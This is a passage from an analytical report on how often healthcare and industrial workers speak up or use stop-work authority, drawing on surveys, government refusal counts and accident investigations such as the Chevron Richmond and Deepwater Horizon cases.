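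Simulations can also detect delay, which questionnaires miss. Krenz and colleagues watched 78 Swiss nurses and doctors in simulated emergencies. According to Lainidi and colleagues' summary of the study, nurses took longer to speak up where the hierarchy was stronger and the leadership more centralised, but they did so just as often. A nurse who waited two minutes would truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether she spoke up, even though that delay could be fatal for a patient who wasn't getting oxygen.

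None of these simulations had the same clinicians predict their response to a problem and then face it, so none gives a clean comparison of intention with behaviour. The rehabilitation survey allows a weaker comparison, between what staff expected to do and what they remembered doing. Its participants read a case in which a senior physician was about to examine a patient's wounds without gloves or freshly disinfected hands. Those with managerial roles rated themselves more likely to speak up than other staff did (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7). But managers did not report speaking up significantly more often, or holding back significantly less, over the previous four weeks.

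### Harm that never reaches the reporting system

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, measured how often hospital staff reported harm to patients. Physicians reviewed the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, and identified 302 harmful events. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events. Hospitals answered for 293 of them, and staff had reported 40 of those, or 14 percent.

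It would be easy to conclude that staff kept quiet about the other 86 percent. But hospital administrators, asked to explain each omission, gave two quite different accounts:

- For 62 percent of all events, staff probably did not see anything to report. For example, there was no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect, or it was so common that people had stopped noticing it.
- For 25 percent, the event was of a type that staff usually reported, but this time they had not.

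Only the second group could be silence in the strict sense, because staff saw no occasion to report the events in the first. Leaving out the first group raises the reporting rate from 14 percent to a little over a third, which is still low but reflects a different problem from the headline figure. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, a type of harm hospitals train people to report, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. They reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, so severity alone did not prompt a report.

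Even "a little over a third" doesn't measure how often staff spoke up. The administrators were guessing, about two years later, at what other people had thought. An unreported event was also not necessarily a secret, since the reviewers found the harm in notes the hospital's own staff had written. A nurse who sees a patient bleeding and calls the doctor has spoken up, even if she never fills in the form.

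The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Of 266 events, hospitals had captured 94 (about 35 percent) and missed 49 percent, while the remaining 16 percent were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

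The whole rise from 14 to 35 percent could have happened without anyone becoming more willing to speak up, because the later report counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Hospitals most often caught the events by reviewing medical records (54 percent of those captured) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 percent), neither of which requires staff to raise a concern. The inspector general's overview, *Adverse Events*, describes the results as similar to those of a decade earlier.

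As in the 2012 report, hospitals missed many more events because staff did not recognise harm than because staff failed to report harm they had recognised. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and another 20 percent were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease. Staff said that only 8 percent of the missed events should have been captured, which is about 4 percent of all events. The equivalent figure in 2012 was 25 percent of all events, but the categories and systems had changed since then, so the difference is not evidence that silence fell by five sixths.

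Once an event is in a hospital's system, failure to recognise harm is a weak explanation for not reporting it. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but they reported five, according to a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen is a small number, but the hospitals had a written duty to report these events.

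### Which figures can be compared

Researchers have no standard way to measure speaking up. Lainidi and colleagues reviewed 76 quantitative studies of healthcare staff and found 45 different measures of silence or voice. Some measures cover what people did, some what they would do, and others whether their workplace welcomes concerns. Researchers observed people in only seven of the studies, almost always in simulations or training. The reviewers rated only eight of the 76 studies as good quality. They also warn against treating silence as simply the absence of voice, since people often raise one concern and withhold another.

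The safest comparisons are therefore within a single study, where the questions and the people are the same. The gap between hand disinfection and prescriptions in the oncology study is solid evidence about what clinicians find hard to say, and so is the finding that the same rehabilitation staff both spoke up and held back. Comparing the rehabilitation clinics' 83 percent with the 32 percent in the latest Silence Kills survey is much less informative, because the first is the share of people who raised any concern in four weeks and the second is a summary of how people generally respond to colleagues' potentially harmful behaviour.

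The 81 percent of answers in favour of speaking up in the oncology study can't be compared directly with the 83 percent of staff who had spoken up in the rehabilitation survey. The first figure is a share of occasions, while the second is a share of people, who may each have had many occasions to speak up. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that clinicians do almost exactly what they say they will. The rough estimate that 73 percent of concerns were voiced is a better comparison for the 81 percent, but those two figures come from different staff facing different problems, and both rely on clinicians' own accounts.

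Like the Silence Kills surveys, these studies did not separate staff with a formal right to speak up from staff without one. In the rehabilitation clinics, staff gave an average of only 4.3 out of 7 when asked whether their supervisors encouraged them to raise safety concerns.

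## How often do industrial workers use stop-work authority?

In a 2010 RAD Group poll, industrial workers said they step in on about two in five of the unsafe acts they see. This is still the closest figure we have to a use rate for stop-work authority. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), written by RAD Group staff, reports that 97 percent of the workers were at companies with a stop-work policy.

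The firm polled more than 2,600 workers online, in ten languages. Two thirds worked in oil and gas services, and they ranged from roustabouts (rig labourers) to chief operating officers. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues reported in *Study: Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts* (2011) that the workers saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and directly intervened in 1.2 of them, or 39 percent after rounding.

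Safety+Health reported the same poll as showing that more than 60 percent of workers would not step in. But the poll measured the share of acts in which workers said they had stepped in, which was 39 percent, and not the share of workers who said they would. The difference matters because the figure would be the same if every worker stepped in about two times out of five, or if about two fifths of workers always stepped in and the rest never did. An employer would need to handle those two workforces quite differently.

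The 39 percent includes informal interventions, such as a word to a workmate, but leaves out cases where workers reported an act without speaking to the person. Many of the companies ran observation programmes, in which employees fill in a card about unsafe behaviour and, at most companies, are also supposed to talk to the person. Workers intervened in 62 percent of the acts they both saw and documented, and only filled in the card for the other 38 percent.

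The card may prompt people to speak up, or people may prefer to write up the cases they have already dealt with. Either way, workers must have stepped in less often than average on the acts they didn't document. If they documented half of the acts they saw, they stepped in on only 16 percent of the rest.

### From stepping in to changed behaviour

Respondents said that 79 percent of their interventions changed the behaviour at once and 48 percent changed it for good. Multiplying these by the share of acts on which workers stepped in gives the outcome for every 100 unsafe acts they saw:

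| | All acts seen | Acts seen and documented |
|---|---|---|
| Worker stepped in | 39 | 62 |
| Behaviour changed at once | 31 | 49 |
| Behaviour changed for good | 19 | 30 |

(Ragain and colleagues give 32 and 20 for the last two figures in the first column, presumably because of rounding.)

About a third of the acts stopped, and about a fifth stopped for good. Out of every 100 acts, 69 continued, 61 because the worker who saw them did not step in and 8 because the intervention failed. If workers had stepped in every time with the same success rate, 79 would have stopped, compared with 39 if they had stepped in no more often but always succeeded. The estimate of 79 is probably too high, since people tend to pick colleagues who will listen, but getting workers to step in more often still seems to offer more than making their interventions more successful. For lasting change the two estimates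 are closer, at 48 and 39.

These are rates per observer, and several people may see the same act. If three workers see a man on a ladder without a harness and each has an independent 39 percent chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one steps in is 1 − 0.61³, or 77 percent. In practice they won't decide independently, because each may leave it to the others, or all three may be wary of the same foreman. The survey therefore can't show how many unsafe acts went unchallenged.

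### The reasons workers gave

The RAD Group asked respondents what the reason usually was when they saw someone doing something unsafe and chose not to intervene. About 25 percent said the other person would become defensive or angry. About 20 percent said it would make no difference, a belief known as *futility*. (The firm's two articles differ by less than a percentage point on each.)

The fear of a bad reaction had some basis. Respondents said that people reacted defensively to 27 percent of interventions and angrily to 16 percent. Yet they overwhelmingly said they would welcome a colleague's intervention themselves. The belief that intervening is futile is harder to reconcile with their other answers, since four in five interventions worked immediately. It is more plausible over the longer term, because about half of the people corrected later went back to the unsafe behaviour.

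The firm, the RAD Group, concluded that workers keep quiet because they have tried to intervene before and failed. This is a guess, because the published results don't connect anyone's reason for silence to their own past attempts, and a worker can expect an angry reply without ever having had one. The firm's press release also said that pressure from the company, supervisors and peers was not the cause. But the two leading reasons cover only about 45 percent of respondents, and neither article lists what the other 55 percent answered, so pressure from above could be a minor reason or a substantial one split across several answers.

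Workers explained their own unsafe behaviour differently from other people's. Eighty-two percent said that others usually act unsafely because they don't want to make the extra effort to do the job safely, but only 8 percent said this about themselves. Most (58.7 percent) said that when they did something unsafe, they usually did not realise it was unsafe, while 11.2 percent said someone was rushing them and 10.4 percent said they did not know the safe way.

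The respondents were a cross-section of their companies, so the people they called lazy were largely people like themselves, and the two sets of answers can't both be right. The RAD Group trusts what people said about themselves and attributes the 82 percent to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to blame someone's character while neglecting their circumstances. That seems too generous, because few people will admit in a survey that they cut corners out of laziness. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Still, if even a third of unsafe acts come from not knowing, a short and polite remark would stop many of them, and accusing a colleague of carelessness at the outset makes them harder to stop.

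### How far to trust the 39 percent

Respondents had to remember how many unsafe acts they saw in a typical week and what they did about each one. Memory errors could make the figure too high or too low, as with the nurses' accounts in the Silence Kills surveys.

The RAD Group also sells training in how to intervene, and a low intervention rate helps to sell it. The firm has advertised the course on its website with the claim that "untrained employees" intervene in fewer than 40 percent of the unsafe activities they see. The 2011 articles give 39 percent for all respondents and do not separate the trained from the untrained, so the survey does not show that training would raise the rate. *Only When Employees Feel Supported Will They Step Up* (2018), an article in the trade magazine Rock Products that also draws on US government safety research, repeats as a finding the firm's conclusion that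 employees want to speak up but lack the skills to do it well.

Most importantly for stop-work authority, the questions were about other people's unsafe acts. Telling a workmate to put his gloves on is usually much easier than telling a supervisor to stop a job he ordered. A chief operating officer who corrects a roustabout also counts as having intervened, though he already has the authority to do so without a stop-work policy. These data can't show how often junior workers halt a job against a superior's wishes, and the rate could be far below 39 percent.

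In a comment under the Drilling Contractor article, a reader describes pointing out an unsafe condition, which the bosses looked at and judged acceptable. An OSHA inspector later noticed the same problem and asked about it, and the reader answered honestly. The reader then got a bad performance review and was laid off. Nobody can check the story, but a worker in that position has to worry about losing their job as well as about a colleague getting defensive.

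### Newer surveys

No survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to match the 2010 design by asking workers how many unsafe acts they saw and how many they stepped in on. The recent ones mostly ask about comfort, confidence and obstacles:

- In the regulator's 2025 survey, described on the page for WorkSafe New Zealand's *segmentation and insights programme*, 85 percent of workers felt comfortable discussing health and safety with anyone at work. The share satisfied with how employers respond to issues was 74 percent, up from 67 percent in 2023.
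- Veriforce, a firm that works on safety in high-risk industries, surveyed 212 people in safety, training, personnel and leadership roles. According to American Oil & Gas Reporter's *Survey Highlights Benefits Of Promoting Psychological Safety* (2025), 40 percent named fear of retribution or other negative consequences as a common barrier to a workplace where people feel safe to speak, and 25 percent named production pressure.
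- In TRADESAFE's *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, a survey of 503 American blue-collar workers, those in non-union workplaces were more likely to report deadline pressure to bypass procedures and had less confidence in reporting systems.

The Veriforce result conflicts with the RAD Group's claim that pressure from above is not the problem, but it doesn't refute that claim. Veriforce asked mostly managers and specialists about barriers in general, while the RAD Group asked a cross-section of staff about their own silence. Still, the 2010 survey isn't strong enough evidence for a firm conclusion that workers simply lack conversational skill.

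### Refusals of dangerous work in Canada

Surveys depend on memory, but some governments count refusals of dangerous work as they are reported. Ontario's labour ministry publishes the number each year alongside safety complaints, deaths and critical injuries, which are serious enough that they must be reported directly to the ministry. The table combines the 2024–25 figures in the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Industrial program sector trends*, *Construction program sector trends* and *Mining program sector trends*, and the Government of Ontario's *Health care sector trends*. The "industrial" category includes shops, schools and government offices as well as factories.

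| | Work refusals | Complaints | Critical injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 181 | 7,458 | 2,187 | 28 |
| Construction | 7 | 4,411 | 425 | 21 |
| Mining | 8 | 199 | 101 | 3 |
| Health care | 10 | 900 | 482 | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 12,968 | 3,195 | 52 |

The Government of Ontario's *Our year in numbers* reports that about 6.7 million workers were under provincial jurisdiction in March 2022. On that basis, the ministry recorded roughly one refusal for every 33,000 workers in a year. It recorded 63 complaints for every refusal.

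Refusals don't seem to be more common where work is more dangerous. Government and education, which had no deaths in 2024–25, accounted for 92 of the 181 industrial refusals. Logging and sawmills had one refusal in six years, against 102 critical injuries. Road construction had none over the same period, against 146 critical injuries and seven deaths, although the ministry received 885 complaints about the sector. Some of the injured may not have been workers, and many of those who were could not have seen the accident coming, so injuries are a poor measure of how often workers had reason to refuse. Even so, it is hard to believe that no road worker in Ontario saw a job that was too dangerous to do in those six years.

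However, the ministry counts only some refusals, as its spokesperson Janet Deline explained in Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met*. When a worker refuses, the employer must investigate and try to settle the matter internally, and notifies the ministry only if that fails. A refusal is recorded as a complaint if it doesn't meet the legal requirements, or if the worker's right to refuse is limited because refusing would directly endanger somebody else.

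The official count therefore omits every refusal that a supervisor settled on the spot, and there may be many. If employers settled 99 of every 100 refusals this way, Ontario would have had about 20,600 in the year, or one for every 325 workers. Even at that rate, a hundred times the official one, most workers would not refuse work in a given year.

Workers do use the right when a danger is new and widely discussed. The ministry received 172 refusal notices in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic began, compared with 206 in all of 2024–25. By June, it had upheld one COVID-19-related refusal out of the almost 300 notices it received in the first months of the pandemic, though employers and workers can often settle a concern without an official order. Complaints were still more common than refusals, with 1,585 about COVID-19 in March 2020.

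Industrial refusals fell from 316 in 2019–20 to 181 in 2024–25, while critical injuries rose by 37 percent. The fall may not mean that workers became less willing to refuse work, because the 2019–20 reporting year ended on 31 March 2020 and so includes that month's surge in notices. Industrial refusals have risen slightly since 2022–23, when there were 155.

Manitoba also records how often inspectors order work to stop, which gives a rough idea of how often workers might have had reason to refuse. Manitoba Workplace Safety and Health's *Workplace Enforcement Activity* lists 346 stop-work orders and 10 worker refusals between April 2024 and 19 January 2025. OHS Insider's *Manitoba Laws & Announcements* (2026) gives 463 orders and five refusals from April 2025 to 8 February 2026. In both periods, inspectors issued about one order for every 13 or 14 inspections. Inspectors may spot hazards that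 crews miss, and may be quicker to call them serious, but reported refusals were still rare compared with the number of times inspectors decided to stop work.

The same sources list 43 alleged reprisals in the earlier period and 59 in the later one. In 2025–26, alleged reprisals outnumbered reported refusals by more than ten to one, so most of them probably followed something other than a refusal reported to the government.

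Ignorance of the law may not explain why so few workers refuse. In *Worker Survey Insights* (2025), from go2HR, an association for British Columbia's tourism and hospitality industry, 88 percent of workers said they were aware of their rights and responsibilities. In Ontario's restaurants, which are similar workplaces, the ministry recorded three refusals and 3,840 complaints in six years. The comparison is loose because the data come from different provinces and the survey question was vague. Workers can also know that they have rights without knowing how to refuse a task. Still, the comparison suggests that reminding workers that they have rights would not change much.

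### The good-faith challenge on American railroads

American *roadway workers*, who work on or near railroad tracks, have a right that is easier to invoke than the general right to refuse. Federal rules give them an "absolute right to challenge in good faith" whether the protection against trains at a job follows the railroad's own rules. They stay clear of the track until the challenge is resolved, and the railroad must have a written procedure for resolving it promptly and fairly. They may also refuse any order to break an on-track safety rule.

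The worker only needs to believe in good faith that the protection doesn't comply with the rules, whereas OSHA's conditions for refusing work require showing that death or serious injury is imminent. The right covers fewer subjects than OSHA's, but it is much less risky to use because the worker can point to a written rule instead of relying on a hunch. A separate rule for city rail systems, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good faith safety challenge*, is broader and lets workers challenge and refuse any assignment they believe is unsafe.

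In its *Safety Alert* (2024), FAMES, a committee of rail unions, managers and federal regulators, described how the right works. Workers can make a challenge at any time, starting with the briefing before a job. The committee said that the worker and the person in charge resolve the "vast majority" of challenges at the job site, but it gave no numbers.

The closest thing to a figure for how often workers use stop-work authority is a paperwork estimate from the Federal Railroad Administration. A table available through GovInfo allows for 80 challenges a year across 20 railroads, at four hours each. It also lists 50,000 roadway workers and 16.35 million job briefings, which works out to one challenge a year for every 625 workers, or one for every 204,000 briefings. But 80 is exactly four per railroad, which looks more like a planning assumption than a tally. The estimate probably covers only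 challenges that turn into formal disputes, since four hours is a long time for a disagreement that two people settle beside the track. The agency's more recent notice, *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025), lists 43,000 roadway workers and allows time for new railroads to write their challenge procedures, but doesn't estimate how many challenges workers make.

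## What do accident investigations show about stop-work authority?

Accident investigators can often use interviews and physical evidence to reconstruct how a crew decided whether to carry on with a dangerous job, which surveys and official counts can't show. One of their most detailed accounts is of a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012. Everyone there had stop-work authority, several people were uneasy about the job, and some advised a shutdown, but nobody formally stopped the work.

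### The Richmond fire

*Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) is the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not issue fines. The report describes how, at about 3:50 p.m., an operator on a routine round found an 18-inch puddle in the crude unit, which distils crude oil into its components. Oil was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet up, and the operator saw that there was no way to isolate it from the rest of the unit. The supervisor and the shift team leader saw about 40 drips a minute. They judged the leak serious but too small to require a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department.

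About 40 people came to the leak over the next few hours. Inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent data showed it would last until 2016. The group therefore suspected local damage that a clamp might fix, such as wear from rubbing against a support. They decided to strip off the insulation to check, while the unit kept running.

They first pulled at the insulation from the ground with a long hooked pole, but the pipe itself moved, so they gave up this method as too dangerous. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it to cut the insulation away. White vapour came out and the firefighters carried on, until oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Hose crews put out the flames, then tried to knock off the remaining insulation with jets of water.

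Oil was now spraying from the pipe, and managers decided to shut down the unit, which takes hours. Before they could finish, a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. The cloud ignited at 6:33 p.m. All 19 survived, including a firefighter who left a burning fire engine and walked out through the flames. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

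### Advice without a stop

Two employees told investigators how they had objected. One had said that the crew should shut down if they could not isolate the pipe. The employee explained, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions." The other suspected that the leak was higher up and asked whether they should stop and rethink the job. Operations managers replied, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." Everybody else seemed to agree with the managers, and the employee stopped arguing: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

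Both employees had used a right to speak up, and both could truthfully say in a survey that they had raised their concern. But they gave an opinion and left the decision to someone else, although Chevron's policy allowed them to stop the job themselves.

Other people at the scene did not know how dangerous the job was. Some firefighters believed the oil in the pipe was about 130°F, when it was close to 640°F. In their review, the firefighters wrote that they had never "put two and two together" when they saw the vapour. The Board thinks some of them would probably have raised concerns if they had known the real temperature. The people deciding what to do also did not know how thin the leaking section was, because the reassuring thickness measurements came from a neighbouring elbow whose steel corroded more slowly.

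An earlier leak at the same refinery shows that objecting did not guarantee a response. In April 2010, operators reported a leak of hot jet fuel and expressed serious concern about keeping the unit running. The unit ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse.

### Whether staff expected backing

In 2008 and 2010, Chevron had surveyed staff at its Richmond refinery about stopping unsafe work. In 2008, 95 percent of the 389 operators and mechanics said that people should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, and 68 percent said they did so themselves. Another 19 percent said they did so within their own team, and 7 percent said they would rarely or never do it. They were less sure of the consequences. When asked how people at the refinery felt about stopping unsafe work, 42 percent said that people would do it and know they would be backed up. The share who said it could get you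 in trouble rose from 7 percent in 2008 to 12 percent in 2010.

The Board also reported that managers and engineers had become less willing to stop unsafe work, with the share who would stop anyone at any time falling from 77 to 64 percent. It called this drop statistically significant, but only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and a standard comparison of the two samples shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger that operators and mechanics grew more afraid of getting in trouble, since chance would produce a rise that large only about one time in 60.

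Chevron agreed with several of the Board's findings but objected to its account of the refinery's safety culture. According to Insurance Journal, the company said that employees and contractors had reported in several of its surveys that they felt supported and that Chevron had a strong safety culture. The 2008 answers partly support both accounts. Most operators and mechanics said they would stop anyone's unsafe work, but fewer than half were confident that the refinery would back someone who did. That confidence probably matters more than stated willingness when the person has to overrule a manager.

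### The case for deciding in advance

The Board concluded that refineries should not rely on stop-work authority to prevent major accidents. People use it only after other protections have failed, often during an emergency. It also depends on one person being willing to contradict a group, which the Board doubted would happen, citing groupthink and the RAD Group's figure of 39 percent. Safety engineers rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*, from most to least effective. The Board placed stop-work authority below written procedures, which are themselves less effective than designing the hazard out. At Richmond, a pipe made of steel with more chromium would have corroded much more slowly, and this protection would not have depended on anyone having the courage to object.

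The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Tosco Avon Refinery Fire* makes much the same argument about an earlier fire at a nearby refinery. In February 1999, workers at Avon were replacing a corroded pipe on a distillation tower that was still running. Naphtha, a liquid that ignites spontaneously at 450°F, shot out of the open pipe onto the tower, whose surface was over 500°F. The fire killed four men and critically injured a fifth.

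Tosco's managers said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. But the unit's operator had argued for shutting down before replacing the pipe, and a maintenance supervisor had decided to go ahead with the tower running. The Board answered that giving individuals this authority is "no substitute" for safety reviews before work starts. Once a job is under way, the pressure to finish it increases, and idle contractors and equipment cost money. To stop the job, a worker may also have to defy a supervisor's direct instruction.

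Time pressure explains less of what happened at Avon than at Richmond, because 13 days passed between the first leak and the fire. The operator raised the right concern with someone who could have acted on it, but lost the argument. If a rule had sent the decision to senior managers and safety specialists, the operator would not have needed to be bold enough to refuse to give way. Tosco's defence also shows that an employer can use the right to stop work against its workers, by blaming them for an accident they had the authority to prevent.

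The Board's remedy is to set the criteria for a shutdown in advance, so that people at a leak only have to check whether the leak meets them. Chevron adopted such a protocol after the Richmond fire. Staff clear non-essential people from the area, and a group with varied expertise meets at a safe distance to work through a checklist. It covers the likely cause of the leak, the pressure and temperature, the pipe's corrosion history, and whether the fluid is toxic or hot enough to ignite by itself. The protocol also lists situations that require shutting down the unit.

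The Board recommended a similar rule for the whole industry. If a leaking fluid poses an immediate danger, for example because it is toxic or close to the temperature at which it ignites without a spark, staff should isolate the pipe or, if they can't, shut down the unit. At Richmond, the oil was at nearly 640°F, its ignition temperature according to Chevron's data sheet. The operator who found the leak had already seen that nobody could isolate the pipe, so the rule would have required a shutdown within minutes of the discovery, more than two hours before the fire.

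This is a strong argument, but the Board did not test it by comparing refineries with and without such rules. Rules also fail when people have the wrong facts. A crew that believed the oil was at 130°F could have followed the criteria correctly and kept working, so the checklist's question about temperature matters a great deal.

Companies break their own rules too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP and the drilling company Transocean did a poor job of following their own policies on major hazards before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 2009, Chevron's specialists recommended that refineries inspect every component of pipes like the one that later failed at Richmond, but the Richmond refinery had not done so.

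Fixed criteria would probably make stop-work authority easier to use as well as less necessary. An operator could point out that the oil was at its ignition temperature and that the rule required a shutdown, which is harder to dismiss than a bad feeling about the job. American railroad workers have a similar advantage when they challenge a job under a written safety rule. The Board also urged California to let individual refinery workers stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened.

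### The Deepwater Horizon crew

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP leased. The explosions killed 11 men. Both companies had told staff that anyone could stop a job, and Transocean's policy called doing so an obligation.

Five weeks earlier, Transocean had brought in Lloyd's Register, a risk-management firm, to study the crew's attitudes to safety. Two inspectors spent several days on the rig and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 workers, according to a summary of press reports by the law firm Parker Waichman. Urbina (2010) reported in the New York Times article *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* that some workers thought drilling was taking priority over planned maintenance.

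In the survey passage that the Board quotes, "almost everyone felt they could raise safety concerns" and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control. Workers said they could confidently approach the rig's managers, but felt they had little influence at divisional or corporate level. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* reports that more than 97 percent felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements. But according to Energy Voice, about 54 percent of the Deepwater Horizon workers said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43 percent across the four rigs in the study.

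Government Executive reconciled these answers by concluding that the crew trusted the managers on the rig and feared the head office. That may be right, but workers can have little influence over a head office without fearing it, and the published percentages don't show whose reprisals they feared. The answers could also differ because the 97 percent figure is about suggesting improvements, while the fear was about reporting problems, including actions that had led to a risky situation.

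The crew may have kept working on the night of the blowout because they didn't recognize the danger, rather than because they feared reprisals. The *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by BOEMRE, then the offshore regulator, found no evidence that anyone on board had identified risks that warranted shutting down that day. A test of the well's cement seal had shown a difference in pressure between two pipes, which should have alerted the crew. They discussed it, ran a second test, and explained the difference away as a "bladder effect", a theory that proved wrong. They most likely believed the seal was sound.

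The regulator nevertheless concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings had contributed to the blowout, a finding reproduced in gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. Both findings can be true if the crew misread the warnings. In that case they did not notice the danger, and a promise of full protection from reprisals would not have led them to stop. Lloyd's Register had warned in March that rig crews "don't know what they don't know". Someone may have had doubts that night and kept them private, but investigators could not interview the 11 men who died.

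### Why accidents can't supply a use rate

Investigators study jobs that went wrong, so they mostly miss the jobs that somebody stopped in time. Suppose refineries have 1,000 dangerous leaks, stopping work always prevents a fire, and one in ten of the leaks where work continues causes a fire.

| Share of leaks at which someone stops the work | Leaks left running | Fires | Fires in which someone had stopped the work |
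|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 0 |

An investigator who examined every fire would find that no one had used the authority in either row, even though workers in the first row used it nine times as often as workers in the second. The cockpit transcripts in the aviation study also left out successes.

Even for the Richmond fire, nobody can calculate the rate at which people used stop-work authority, because the Board gives no counts. It reports only that "some" people were uncomfortable and "some" recommended a shutdown. These accounts also come from interviews after the fire, when anyone would be inclined to remember having had doubts. The two employees' descriptions of what they said are probably more reliable than vague memories of unease, but those employees were also explaining their part in a disaster.

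The investigations show how stop-work authority can fail. At both Richmond and Avon, someone argued for a shutdown and the people in charge kept the unit running. A formal right and a timely objection may therefore not be enough, though these cases don't show how common such refusals are.

### Stopping a task and stopping a process

Richmond workers had successfully used stop-work authority in other situations. The Board's examples include a skipped step in a procedure, unsafe weather, the wrong protective equipment and poor precautions when working at height, though it doesn't say how many times workers stopped work. But it claims that the authority is unreliable for dealing with leaks, vibration and other faults in a running process, especially when the response may be a shutdown.

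A missing harness is easy to see, and a rule usually requires the worker to wear one. At Richmond the danger was inside the pipe, and no one person at the scene had all the facts about its temperature, thickness and steel. Putting on a harness also takes only a minute, while shutting down the crude unit takes hours and stops the first step in refining the oil. An employee who was wrong about the leak would have halted production for nothing, a more serious mistake than wrongly telling a colleague to put on a harness.

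Companies may also give their staff more practice with the simpler hazards. The Board found that BP and Transocean had paid more attention to personal safety than to the controls that prevent major accidents. Workers in such a company may become very good at spotting a missing glove, but that does little to prepare them for a puzzling pressure reading.

Stopping the task may not remove the danger either. A climber without a harness is safe once he comes down, but if a firefighter had halted the insulation job at Richmond, hot oil would still have been leaking from a corroded pipe. To make the unit safe, someone had to begin a shutdown, which is a complicated job. In a running process, a worker who objects often has to get other people to act, so a right to make them stop is only part of what the worker needs. Halting the insulation job would still have helped, because the attempts to strip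 the pipe made the leak worse. Tests on the metal suggest that the hooked pole may have pierced the pipe.

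## Why do people who hold the right stay quiet?

A written right to speak up or stop work is mainly a promise that the employer won't punish anyone for using it, but most people who explain their silence give reasons other than fear of punishment. They aren't sure the hazard is real, they expect nobody to listen, or they don't want to humiliate a colleague. Some assume that a more senior person will deal with the problem, and others dread holding up the job and then having to defend the delay.

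A simple decision rule shows how these reasons fit together. A person speaks up when:

chance of being heeded × harm avoided > personal cost

Whether people speak up depends on their own estimates of how much harm they would prevent, how likely others are to listen, and how much trouble they would bring on themselves. Someone who doubts the danger, or thinks a colleague will step in anyway, expects to prevent less harm by speaking. Someone who thinks speaking up is futile puts the chance that others will listen near zero. An angry colleague, a late job and an awkward investigation all add to the expected trouble.

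The rule simplifies a model in *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014), which drew on interviews with 32 doctors and nurses at seven Swiss oncology units. The interviewer avoided words such as "trade-off" when asking about times participants had worried about a patient's safety. Several participants used such words anyway, and described weighing the risk to the patient against the personal consequences of speaking up.

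### Doubt about the danger

About a third of the oncology staff talked at length about how large a risk had to be before it justified speaking up. They readily raised worries about medication, but usually didn't think a breach of the hygiene rules was serious enough. One resident (a doctor in specialist training) would say "Stop" to someone entering an isolation room without the right clothing, but would say nothing about a missed hand disinfection.

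These judgments may partly be excuses. In a survey by the same researchers, oncology staff were much less willing to mention unwashed hands than an unchecked prescription, though they thought both were equally dangerous. Schwappach and Gehring acknowledge that people who stayed quiet may decide afterwards that the risk was low.

They also summarise a survey by Lyndon and colleagues, which gives firmer evidence that perceived danger matters. Labour and delivery staff read case descriptions, and their rating of the potential harm predicted their willingness to speak up better than any other single factor. But 12 percent were reluctant to speak up even when they thought the potential for harm was high, so doubt can't be the whole explanation.

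People doubt their own judgment more when the other person outranks them. A junior doctor who sees a senior doctor do something odd has to consider whether the senior doctor knows better. One nurse in the oncology interviews had noticed doctors dressing wounds in unsterile gloves, which went against the nurse's training. But the nurse had never seen a wound get worse because of it, and wondered what the evidence was. That was a reasonable question, and it shows why "just speak up" is not very useful advice for someone who may be wrong.

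Industrial workers have similar doubts. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. They concluded that whether a worker stops an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as the worker's willingness. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) summarizes the obstacles, which included disagreement about the risk and workers' sense of their own credibility.

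Tim Page-Bottorff, a safety consultant, argues in Professional Safety (2024) that workers are often unsure about more than the hazard, and may not know whether they have the authority to stop a particular job or how their supervisor will react. He thinks this uncertainty leads to fear and then paralysis, so the question about the hazard goes unanswered. The article offers a practitioner's opinion and no new data, but its point about authority matters because a right can't affect people's decisions if they don't know how to use it.

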